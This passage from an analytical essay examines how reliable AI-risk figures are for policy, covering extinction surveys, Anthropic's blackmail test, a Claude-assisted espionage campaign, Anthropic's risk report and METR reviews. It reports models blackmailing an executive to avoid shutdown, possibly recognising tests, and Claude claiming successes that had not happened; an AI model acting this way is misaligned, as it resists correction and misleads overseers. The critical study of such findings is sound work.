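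That is a good answer to the charge of selection bias, but if people who had barely considered the subject gave the same number as everyone else, 5% may simply be what people write when they mean "small, but not zero". The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, found an effect of this kind among the public. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100, while people who answered in odds, with examples of rare events beside the question, gave about 1 in 30 million. AI researchers are more used to probabilities, so the effect on them is presumably smaller.

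Newer surveys haven't settled the matter. A 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues had about 50% more respondents than AI Impacts' 2023 survey, but only 4% of those invited took part. For another study published in 2025, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts. Of these, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek resources and resist being switched off. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. This may be because reading the arguments makes people worry, or because people who are already worried are more likely to read them.

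All this is decent evidence that many AI researchers don't dismiss the possibility of extinction, but it doesn't measure how likely extinction is.

### Whether extinction probabilities can guide policy

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that officials shouldn't use such probabilities at all. They hold that a government owes its citizens an explanation when it restricts what they may do, for instance by stopping companies from releasing open AI models. In their view, "experts said 10%" doesn't explain a restriction unless the experts can show how they arrived at that number.

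They then consider possible sources for the estimate. It can't have come from past cases, because AI has never caused an extinction. People have used animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but neither shows whether companies will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* adds that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low probability, but that it would apply only to today's technology.

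A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but astronomers can use physics and data from thousands of small impacts to work out how large an asteroid would have to be to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI rest on personal judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of prediction. It rewarded them for persuading each other over several months, but few changed their minds. The experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and a quarter of them gave 12% or more. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

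Forecasters accept much of this but reply that people who refuse to give a number are still guessing. An official who calls a risk "negligible" has also estimated it, only less clearly. Grace similarly argues that policy decisions are already bets on guesses about the future, though she also thinks people should treat the survey's forecasts as rough and not act on the exact numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor make such a guess themselves when they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, a judgement about probability with no more data behind it than the estimates they reject.

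Forecasters can normally earn trust through their record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record could be long enough for rare events. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. They differ only on the 1% of events that are less likely than that, and only slightly on those, so their average scores differ by roughly 0.01², or 0.0001. To distinguish a gap that small from chance, each would have to make on the order of 100 million forecasts (1 ÷ 0.01⁴) under the logarithmic scoring rule, and a trillion under another common rule.

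This result depends on the two forecasting different events. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough under the logarithmic rule. If every question also concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. For example, someone who gives a 1% chance to each of a thousand one-in-a-million events should expect ten of them to happen, but almost certainly none will. Systematic overestimation of rare events can therefore be detected, although Narayanan and Kapoor call it "empirically undetectable". Their broader point still holds. A person who is good at judging the odds of rare bank failures may be no better than anyone else at judging AI.

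Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero if the event happens, which encourages forecasters to avoid very low numbers. These suspicions are reasonable, but nobody has measured the effects, and some pressures push estimates down. For example, many AI researchers' salaries depend on governments letting the work continue. Narayanan and Kapoor find the reasons for underestimation less persuasive and set them aside because they argue that people who want restrictions carry the burden of proof.

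The last part of their argument is about using these numbers in cost-benefit calculations. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk seems to justify stopping AI development, so it matters a great deal whether the true figure is 1% or 0.01%. But officials don't seem to read the numbers that way. Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, put the chance of AI doom at 15% and called this techno-optimism.

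Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes a way to keep numerical estimates of catastrophe while showing how little evidence supports them. Experts would give three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For example, if you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you might guess a 1/3 chance of rolling a star. But you have evidence for a star on only one of the six faces and against it on two. You haven't seen the other three, so a star is *plausible* on up to four.

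In one study, a group of people concerned about AI put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 25%, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. Lohn shows that the 25% could stand for very different states of mind:

| | Certain of catastrophe | Certain of none | Ignorant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Almost no evidence | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 |

Both rows give a probability of 25%, because a quarter of the evidence in each is for catastrophe. A minister would want to know which row an expert had in mind. Experts would still have to make up the three numbers, so giving them wouldn't add any evidence, but it would keep readers from mistaking a guess for a measurement.

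### The 96% blackmail rate

Test results look more reliable than opinions because they are based on counts. In June 2025 Anthropic published a study in which researchers had 16 AI models from several developers handle email at invented companies. In the most famous scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. The researchers ran the scenario 100 times for each model and counted the runs in which it threatened to expose the affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each did so in 96% of its runs.

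The percentage is the share of repeated runs of one story in which a model resorted to blackmail. More runs would make that share more precise, but they couldn't show how often anything like the story happens in an office. The researchers had deliberately left the model few ways to avoid being replaced other than blackmail, and they wrote that they had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real use.

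The blackmail rate also varied widely with the details. When the researchers asked Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it chose blackmail in 55% of runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real and in 6.5% of runs where it wrote that it was being tested. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini misunderstood the original scenario, and in an adapted version they chose blackmail in 9% and 1% of runs, respectively.

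A Fortune headline gave leading AI models a blackmail rate of up to 96% when their goals or existence are threatened. The headline kept "up to" but applied the figure to threats in general, though it came from one invented scenario. The test can show how models behave in that scenario but not how often they will face one like it, just as a crash test shows what happens when a car hits a wall but not how many drivers will hit one. Sceptics dismissed the study as a stunt because the researchers had written the scenario to get that result, but crash tests are also staged and are still useful.

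At least one Anthropic researcher hasn't taken the number to describe AI in general. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub (2025) linked to the study as an example of "some issues" but still considered most current models "pretty well aligned", while remaining very worried about future ones.

Anthropic later reported that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onward, the first of which came out in October 2025, never chose blackmail in this test. A rate of 0% is about as hard to interpret as one of 96%, because the newer models may be safer or may have learned to recognise the test. The second explanation is plausible because newspapers around the world had described the scenario. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists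 among the limitations of its assessment the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Officials can now draw on real incidents as well as invented scenarios. In September 2026 a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on incidents involving AI agents. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) told senators that they needed reliable information about "what we have actually observed from AI systems". But incidents have their own problems as evidence. For example, a developer may be the only one who saw what happened.

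### How much of an espionage campaign AI carried out

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in a spying campaign against roughly 30 organisations. It said AI had carried out 80% to 90% of the campaign. A month later Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, testified about the campaign to two subcommittees of the House Committee on Homeland Security. The committee published his written statement in the same file as the *Testimony of Royal Hansen* (2025), by a Google vice-president.

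In the statement, Graham said that Claude automated 80% to 90% of the campaign's *tasks*, and that human operators reviewed its output and directed it in the rest. Graham gave this percentage as an example to support a "preliminary estimate" that one operator with Claude could do the work of a ten-person team. The two figures roughly agree, because if one person did the remaining 10% to 20% of the work, the whole job would otherwise have taken five to ten people.

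But that calculation works only if every task takes a human about the same effort, and Graham didn't explain what counted as a task. Counting an automated search and a decision to steal a database as one task each would make the human contribution look tiny. Graham also listed limits that the percentage doesn't reflect. Claude often reported successes that hadn't happened, so the operators had to check its results. It asked for human approval at several important points and used no fundamentally new techniques. Most of the attempted break-ins failed.

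The claim grew stronger at the hearing itself, according to the transcript in Rev's *Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*.

| Speaker | What AI did |
|---|---|
| Graham, in writing | Automated 80% to 90% of the campaign's tasks |
| Graham, speaking | Automated 80% to 90% of "the work that previously required humans to do" |
| Representative Brecheen | Showed that complex attacks need "little to no human interaction" |
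| Representative Magaziner | Powered the first known "AI powered cyber attack against our country" |

When speaking, Graham changed a share of tasks into a share of human labour and left out the false results and the human approvals, but did mention that only a handful of break-ins succeeded and later told a questioner that the methods weren't new. Brecheen spoke before Graham, so Brecheen's wording must have come from elsewhere, but it contradicts Graham's written statement. Magaziner's version is wrong in a different way. Graham had claimed only the first documented case of a successful and *highly autonomous* campaign, and Hansen described in written testimony how government-backed hackers were already using AI for research, troubleshooting and writing. Graham's statement lists foreign governments and global companies among the targets but doesn't specify how many were American.

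Magaziner used the attack to argue against selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Graham had also argued for chip export controls, in writing and in person. Anthropic has a commercial interest in keeping its Chinese competitors short of chips and in selling AI to defenders.

Security researchers objected mainly that they couldn't check anything. Kevin Beaumont, who had criticized the 80% ransomware figure weeks earlier, complained that Anthropic's public report left out the technical traces other companies would need to look for the same attackers. Graham later testified that Anthropic had shared such traces with partners. Those traces help the partners defend themselves, but outsiders still can't recalculate Anthropic's percentage, because only Anthropic has the full record of what the attackers asked Claude to do. The AI researcher Yann LeCun accused the company of frightening people with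 dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence.

Anthropic's first announcement also misstated the speed, describing thousands of requests per second. The company corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". The original figure could have been too high by a factor of hundreds. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting it promptly and publicly, but the error is also a reason for someone else to check such numbers.

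The campaign itself is still credible. Anthropic had to admit that spies had used its product for about two weeks before it caught them, which a company would have little reason to invent. Like other vendors, Anthropic is most reliable about what it saw in its own systems. Officials can reasonably accept its claim that hackers used Claude for much of a real campaign, but they should treat the 80% to 90% figure as one company's unexplained estimate.

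### Anthropic's claim that the risk was low

Developers often claim that their models are safe without giving a number that critics could dispute. In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning AI systems acting on aims their developers didn't intend, as "low", up from "very low" in February.

Anthropic built its rating from smaller judgements expressed in words. For example, it concluded that severe hidden misalignment across all of a model's behaviour was "very unlikely". It gave four reasons, each of which alone supported only a rating of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several weak reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they fail independently. Suppose each of four checks would miss a problem 20% of the time. If their failures were unrelated, all four would miss it in 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, of cases. If they all failed in the same cases, because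 the model behaved better in tests than in real use, the chance would stay at 20%.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the claim for METR, the organisation behind the "time horizon" measure, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

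METR found Anthropic's claim that the risk is low probably true, but the case for it unreliable. METR's reason for agreeing also matters, because if a model is safe due to its limited abilities, the next model may not be, and a good report on the old one won't help much in judging the new one. A politician could accurately quote the review as "METR agrees that the risk is low" or as "METR finds Anthropic's evidence inadequate", but either quotation alone would mislead.

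Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

METR got much more access for its next assessments but could publish less of the evidence. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, this time from AI that speeds up AI research. They also thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other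 developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see roughly how much is missing, but they have to take METR's word for the conclusion.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and too many personal connections to the industry. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

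METR doesn't seem to approve everything it reviews. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support a February 2026 claim that the risk from automated AI research was very low. But METR's reviewers have tended to accept Anthropic's overall conclusions, and outsiders can't tell how much that reflects evidence they haven't seen.

Anthropic has disclosed information that a company wanting only to reassure people would probably have withheld. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, lists sections on unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources and on a production training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour.

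Anthropic has been less careful when writing to politicians. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. One concerns Anthropic's letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. The letter said the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals, a claim Anthropic later backed away from. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since agreed that the company could have handled the letter better.

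## How much evidence governments should need before they act

METR's reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, even though they found its evidence inadequate. Officials are in a similar position when a figure they have relied on turns out to be unreliable. They should stop quoting it, but its unreliability doesn't settle whether they should change the policy.

An official who quotes a figure needs evidence for it, but a government adopting a policy needs enough evidence to think that acting is better than not acting. That depends on the policy's drawbacks and what it might prevent. A policy can be good even if a figure used to support it is unreliable. Britain, for example, didn't need to know how many deepfakes people share before banning tools that make fake nudes. And even an accurate count of AI-enabled attacks wouldn't show that a particular law would reduce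 them.

Discrediting an estimate of a risk doesn't show that the risk is small. Readers should go back to the level of risk they would have assumed without the estimate, which is seldom zero.

These questions were mixed together in the 2024 debate over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes an open letter in which Representative Zoe Lofgren and others objected that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. The objection described the past fairly, but the bill was mainly about future models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". An article in Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, noted that many people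 calling for "evidence-based policy" doubted that AI could ever be catastrophic. It suggested they were implying that governments should leave such risks alone until more was known.

### The case for evidence-based AI policy

The fullest case comes from a group of researchers that includes Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University. Seventeen of them made it in September 2024, the month of Newsom's veto: Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. In July 2025 they and three others published a revised version in the journal Science, which Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* introduces. Their argument has roughly six steps:

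1. AI policy can do harm as well as good, so it should reflect what scientists know about the risks and how to reduce them.
2. That knowledge is limited. The evidence on scams and fake intimate images is strong, but experts disagree about biological attacks and loss of control.
3. Researchers should measure marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines.
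4. Policies that commit a government heavily should require strong evidence of risk.
5. Governments can speed up the production of evidence, for example by making companies disclose more.
6. People who disagree about the future can still agree now on what to do if particular evidence appears.

The demand for strong evidence before governments make heavy commitments is the most disputed part. In 2024 the group wrote that "highly committal policy" should meet a "high evidentiary standard", but didn't define either term. It warned that major laws could do more harm than good if legislators didn't understand the risks. That is plausible, but a decision not to legislate could plausibly do the same. The 2025 version drops the demand and acknowledges that industries have used calls for evidence to delay regulation.

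The group does not think governments must wait for harm before they act. After his veto, Newsom commissioned a report from several of its members and others. That report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), counts predictions, simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence, alongside observed harm. This makes early action easier to justify, but it also lets in projections, which can be as weak as some economic forecasts from consultancies, so someone still has to decide how much weight each one deserves.

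### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues reply that too high a standard of evidence can keep governments ignorant, because the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Subtle harms are harder to study than obvious ones, so researchers know less about them. A good safety record can also mislead, as when the space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions and exploded on the tenth. More evidence of the same kind wouldn't correct these problems.

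Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the label is process regulation. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules would supply the missing information.

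They propose 15 goals. Governments would set up institutes to study AI and require developers to register their most advanced systems. Developers would also have to document:

- each system's intended uses and basic features
- their own risk assessments, and independent ones
- their plans for reducing risks
- what happens after release
- their security, computing resources and shutdown procedures

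Regulators would see these documents in full, and the public would see redacted versions. Courts could compare documents from different developers. The last three goals are to label AI-generated content, protect whistleblowers, and report incidents.

Casper and colleagues then scored governments against the list as of February 2025.

| Government | Adopted | Partly adopted | Proposed only |
|---|---|---|---|
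| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 |

They also scored a Brazilian bill that the Senate had passed but that wasn't yet law. No government let courts compare developers' documents in the way they proposed. The last three countries each got their single point for having an AI institute.

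The scores count rules on paper and don't measure how much useful evidence those rules produced. They are also nearly two years old. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that by February 2026, jurisdictions including China, the EU and the United States had begun to introduce measures such as safety evaluations, disclosure requirements and incident reporting.

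One objection to the 15 goals is that they would burden developers. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest companies have already promised to meet some of the most demanding ones. That is less reassuring for smaller companies, though most of the requirements would apply only to the most advanced systems. Another objection is that the resulting information could lead to stricter rules later. They reply that evidence is supposed to persuade policymakers, and that the information could lead to stricter rules only by doing so.

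A harder problem is that developers would write most of the documents themselves. Casper and colleagues note that lawyers already advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opponent could use such records in court. They hope that compulsory documentation and outside scrutiny would overcome this reluctance. But engineers might still write vague risk assessments if they know a court may read them, so the independent assessments on the list are probably worth more than the internal ones.

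The two groups disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both want more disclosure, testing and incident reporting, but they differ over rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Bommasani and colleagues objected in 2024 that "no solid evidence" supported the numbers governments had chosen, and wanted more rigorous studies first. Casper and colleagues agree that computing power can be a poor guide to risk, but would still use such thresholds for process rules, because a badly chosen number would at worst make some companies do unnecessary paperwork. Their argument is the better one for a rule that only requires registration, but it wouldn't justify using the same number to decide which models a company may release.

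### Whether AI is like tobacco and fossil fuels

Casper and colleagues support their warning with the history of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which spent decades saying that the science was too uncertain to act on. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". To show the resemblance to arguments about AI, Casper and colleagues print three unlabelled quotations and ask readers to guess the subject of each. One comes from a doctor's testimony on tobacco in 1965, one from a paper against climate action in 1990, and one from Lofgren's letter about AI.

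They also point out that five of the 17 people behind the 2024 statement had company ties that it didn't list. One was a vice-president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI companies. The 2025 version discloses these ties. Links to industry extend well beyond this group. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, in which 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or received funding from them. That measure is broad enough to count a small grant from years ago, but it shows how hard it would be to find experts with no connection to the industry.

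The analogy between AI and smoking has weaknesses. The US Surgeon General had concluded by 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so people who asked for more proof in 1965 were resisting strong evidence about harm that had already happened. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe. Climate change and ozone depletion are closer parallels, because scientists predicted damage before they could detect it, and the predictions led people to look for it.

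Casper and colleagues also chose cases in which the warnings proved right. To judge how much to trust early warnings, one would have to include warnings that proved wrong or exaggerated, such as those about deepfakes in the 2024 elections.

Commercial interests don't all favour denying risks either. AI Frontiers concedes that some leading figures in AI emphasise its risks, whereas tobacco companies played down the danger of smoking. Vendors can also profit from exaggerated threats.

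The quotation game shows only that the three speakers used similar words. "The evidence is too weak" was a bad argument about tobacco because the evidence was strong. The same words would have been correct about the claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks. History is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay and to check their claims about the evidence, but it can't show that those claims are wrong.

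### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice governments face when AI changes faster than researchers can study it. Acting too early may lead to ineffective or harmful rules, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious risks.

Waiting doesn't reliably produce better evidence, because some obstacles don't go away with time. Developers keep much of what they know private, and competition gives them reasons to release models quickly. Scientists can't yet reliably explain why a model produces a particular answer. Standard tests can also miss important faults. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained models to sound warmer, and the models then made errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, 10 to 30 percentage points more often. Their scores on standard tests hardly changed. Bengio and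 colleagues warn that failing to find a risk doesn't show that the risk is low.

A common response is adaptive governance, which *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) describes as acting on the best available evidence, stating the uncertainties, watching the results and revising the rules. The paper rejects broad restrictions based only on speculative claims. This is sensible advice when a government can notice and reverse its mistakes. But Bommasani and colleagues warn in the California report that early choices about technology and its governance can be hard to change later. Adaptation also can't help with a disaster too large to recover from.

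### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows when a government needs better evidence and when it doesn't. Suppose a measure costs $10 million and would fully prevent a loss of $1 billion. It pays for itself on average if the probability of the loss is higher than the cost divided by the loss:

$10 million ÷ $1 billion = 1%

If experts put the probability between 2% and 10%, the measure would save between $20 million and $100 million on average. The top of the range is five times the bottom, but the government should act at any probability in that range, so more research on the probability wouldn't change the decision.

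If the range is 0.1% to 10%, the average saving is anywhere from $1 million to $100 million, which doesn't settle whether to act. Averaging the range gives 5.05% if every value is equally likely, and about 2.1% if belief is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that 0.1% to 1% is as likely as 1% to 10%. Both averages favour acting, but the range itself doesn't support either assumption, and someone who thinks the truth is probably close to 0.1% could get an average below 1%. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) identifies the same difficulty in a rule that requires precautions once an AI system's probability of being sentient passes a threshold. Nobody can apply the rule with confidence if they can't tell which side of the threshold a system is on.

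If the measure prevents only a quarter of the expected loss, the break-even probability rises from 1% to 4%. That falls within the range of 2% to 10%, so the range no longer shows whether the measure is justified. Uncertainty about whether a policy works can therefore matter as much as uncertainty about the risk, though people argue about it much less.

**An irreversible measure and new information.** Suppose the probability is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%, a free study will show which after a year, and a tenth of the danger falls within that year. The government can commit the whole $10 million now, wait for the study, or start now with the option of stopping after a year, having spent $1 million. The table gives the average net benefit of each choice compared with never acting.

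| Choice | If the risk is 10% | If the risk is 0.1% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit fully now | $90 million | −$9 million | $40.5 million |
| Wait, then act only if the risk is 10% | $80 million | $0 | $40 million |
| Start now, stop if the risk is 0.1% | $90 million | −$0.9 million | About $44.6 million |

Full commitment is only slightly better than waiting, and it would be worse if less than 9% of the danger fell within the year. The measure the government can cancel is better than both, because it protects people during the study and wastes little money if the risk turns out to be low.

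The study is worth about $4 million here, the difference between the first and third rows. A reporting rule that revealed the same information would be worth as much, even if it prevented no harm itself. This is the reasoning behind the process rules that Casper and colleagues want. But information has this value only if it could change the decision. If the measure were fully effective and the range were 2% to 10%, the study would be worth nothing, because the government should go ahead whatever the result.

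The example is easier than most real decisions because the size of the loss is known. If the loss were $1 trillion, the break-even probability would be 0.001%, and even the lowest estimate in the wider range would justify spending $10 million. If the possible loss were human extinction, almost any probability would justify the spending, so officials have to examine more closely whether the measure would work and what harm it might do.

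### The proposal for a scientific consensus

Governments also need someone to supply the ranges. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, divides the work into generating evidence, synthesising it and forming a consensus. Universities and companies generate evidence, and the International AI Safety Report synthesises it. Bommasani found no established process for forming a consensus and proposed giving that job to NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that drew more than 16,000 people in 2024.

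The model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments and organisations nominate its experts, who reach agreement by discussion instead of voting. When they can't agree, they use standard terms for likelihood and can record dissent. Governments review the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto changes that misrepresent the science.

Bommasani suggests that NeurIPS start with a permanent working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after. Early topics could include which tests of AI models governments should trust and how to decide which models a law covers. These are good choices because scientists know a lot about both and laws already depend on the answers.

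Bommasani expects two main objections, that policy isn't NeurIPS's business and that AI researchers disagree too much. Bommasani replies that NeurIPS already publishes work on policy, and that climate scientists also disagreed strongly at first. People who disagree about a risk may still agree on how to measure it. Bommasani also acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on industry funding, but thinks it can manage this conflict much as it handles reviewers' conflicts of interest. That seems optimistic, since the conference can't step aside from its main funders the way a reviewer can step aside from one paper.

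Consensus can also hide the most important disagreements. Critics say the IPCC's reports tend to emphasise expected outcomes, where agreement is easier, and play down extreme ones. Bommasani notes that extreme risks are also where AI experts disagree most. In the worked example, suppose three-quarters of a panel put the probability at 0.5% and the rest put it at 10%. The majority's estimate is below the 1% break-even point, but the panel's average is about 2.9%. A government that received only the majority's estimate might wrongly decide not to act, so a panel should report the spread of its members' estimates.

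### Whether one standard should apply to benefits, costs and risks

It seems clear that anyone quoting figures such as PwC's $15.7 trillion, the €31 billion cost of the EU's AI Act or a 10% chance of extinction should state the assumptions behind them. It is harder to say whether governments should demand equally strong evidence of risks, benefits and costs before they act.

The best argument for holding evidence for and against a rule to the same standard is that mistakes in either direction harm people. A death caused by a rule that delayed a useful medical tool is as bad as a death caused by a faulty tool. Unequal standards also distort estimates of a rule's net benefit. Suppose a rule would cost $50 million and prevent $60 million in harm, and both estimates are equally weak. Using both gives a net gain of $10 million. Rejecting only the harm estimate as too speculative gives a net loss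 of $50 million, even though the evidence hasn't changed. Rejecting only the cost estimate would be just as misleading.

Equal treatment would also expose people who demand evidence from others but offer little themselves. Tran and colleagues write that the low number of sources in business comments "conflicts deeply" with the industry's calls for evidence-based policymaking. They didn't check whether the businesses in their sample had made such calls, so this doesn't prove that particular companies were hypocritical. They also mention research by Hemmerich and colleagues, which found that opponents of US tobacco rules relied more than supporters on sources that had conflicts of interest or weren't peer reviewed.

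Others want a stricter standard of evidence for one side, but they disagree about which. Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on what a government owes its citizens, and they put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. A ban can also prevent people from discovering a technology's benefits, so evidence that the ban was a mistake may never appear.

*Regulating AI* (2026), a study of policy reports from US states, describes the opposite approach, the precautionary principle, under which the people promoting a technology would have to show that its benefits justify its spread. The strongest reason for this is that developers know the most about their systems and earn the profits, while other people may bear much of the harm. If uncertainty always counts in a developer's favour, the developer has little reason to reduce it. Many governments already make drug companies show that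 a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. That works partly because a trial can test a medicine for its stated use. But people use a general-purpose AI model for thousands of things, and its developer couldn't prove the benefit of each one in advance.

Both arguments for a stricter standard depend on facts that vary from case to case, mainly who holds the information and which mistake would be harder to undo, so they don't justify always holding the same side to it. A government that wants to ban a type of research indefinitely should need strong evidence, because the ban could prevent anyone from learning that it was a mistake. A developer that wants to publish a very capable model for anyone to download should also need strong evidence, because it can't recall the model afterwards.

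## Tests a figure should pass before policy relies on it

Governments and scientists already have several tests for whether a number is good enough to use. Nobody designed them for AI, but together they would catch most of the faults in the AI figures that politicians quote. Their main weakness is that the strictest rules apply to official statistics, and most AI figures come from elsewhere.

### Britain's statistics code

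Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation maintains a code that producers of official statistics must follow. The current edition, the *Code of Practice for Statistics* (2025), has ten principles under three headings: the trustworthiness of the people who produce the numbers, the quality of their data and methods, and the value of the results to users.

Another part of the code matters more for AI, because it applies to any figure that a public body uses in public, including figures from outside government. Public bodies should:

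- publish their figures before they quote them, or at the same time
- tell readers where the figures come from, explain their limits, and avoid cherry-picking or undue certainty
- follow professional analysts' advice on how to use them

In autumn 2022, Home Office ministers cited figures that the department had not published. According to Research Live's *Concerns raised over transparency of Home Office statistics*, the home secretary, Priti Patel, told Parliament in September that 60% of people arriving in small boats that summer were Albanian, but the department released no statistics on this until 2 November. Another minister then said that one in five adult Albanian men claimed to be under 18, for which the department had published no data. The fact-checker Full Fact complained, and the head of the Office for Statistics Regulation wrote to the department that ministers should use published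 official statistics where possible.

The code also covers accurate statements that mislead by giving an impression that "the wider relevant statistical evidence would not support". In May 2026 the UK Statistics Authority, OSR's parent body, wrote to the Conservative politician Kemi Badenoch, who had told Parliament that 1.5 million more people were out of work and claiming universal credit, a welfare benefit, than when the prime minister took office. The authority was concerned that listeners would think the growth had begun with this government and was mainly due to its policies.

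The UK government's press release about eight million deepfakes seems to break the rule on sources. It gave no source for the number, though it came out about three months after the current edition of the code. OSR can criticise such a figure publicly. Its stronger sanction is to remove the accreditation it gives to good official statistics, but it can't do that here because the deepfake figure was not accredited.

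### American rules on information quality

The Information Quality Act lets people ask a US federal agency to correct its information. Congress passed the act in December 2000 without holding hearings on it, as one section of a spending law of more than 700 pages (Copeland, 2006, *The Information Quality Act*). The act left the details to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB).

OMB's guidelines are stricter for "influential" information, which has a clear and substantial effect on important policies or private decisions. For this information, agencies should generally disclose enough about their data and methods for a qualified outsider to redo the analysis and get similar results. The guidelines also cover outside figures that an agency circulates in a way that suggests it agrees with them. On paper, an agency that repeats a vendor's number this way becomes responsible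 for it, which should discourage laundering. But OMB exempted press releases, where many such numbers appear. The act also covers federal agencies but not Congress, so nobody could have used it to challenge the House committee's version of IBM's "one in six".

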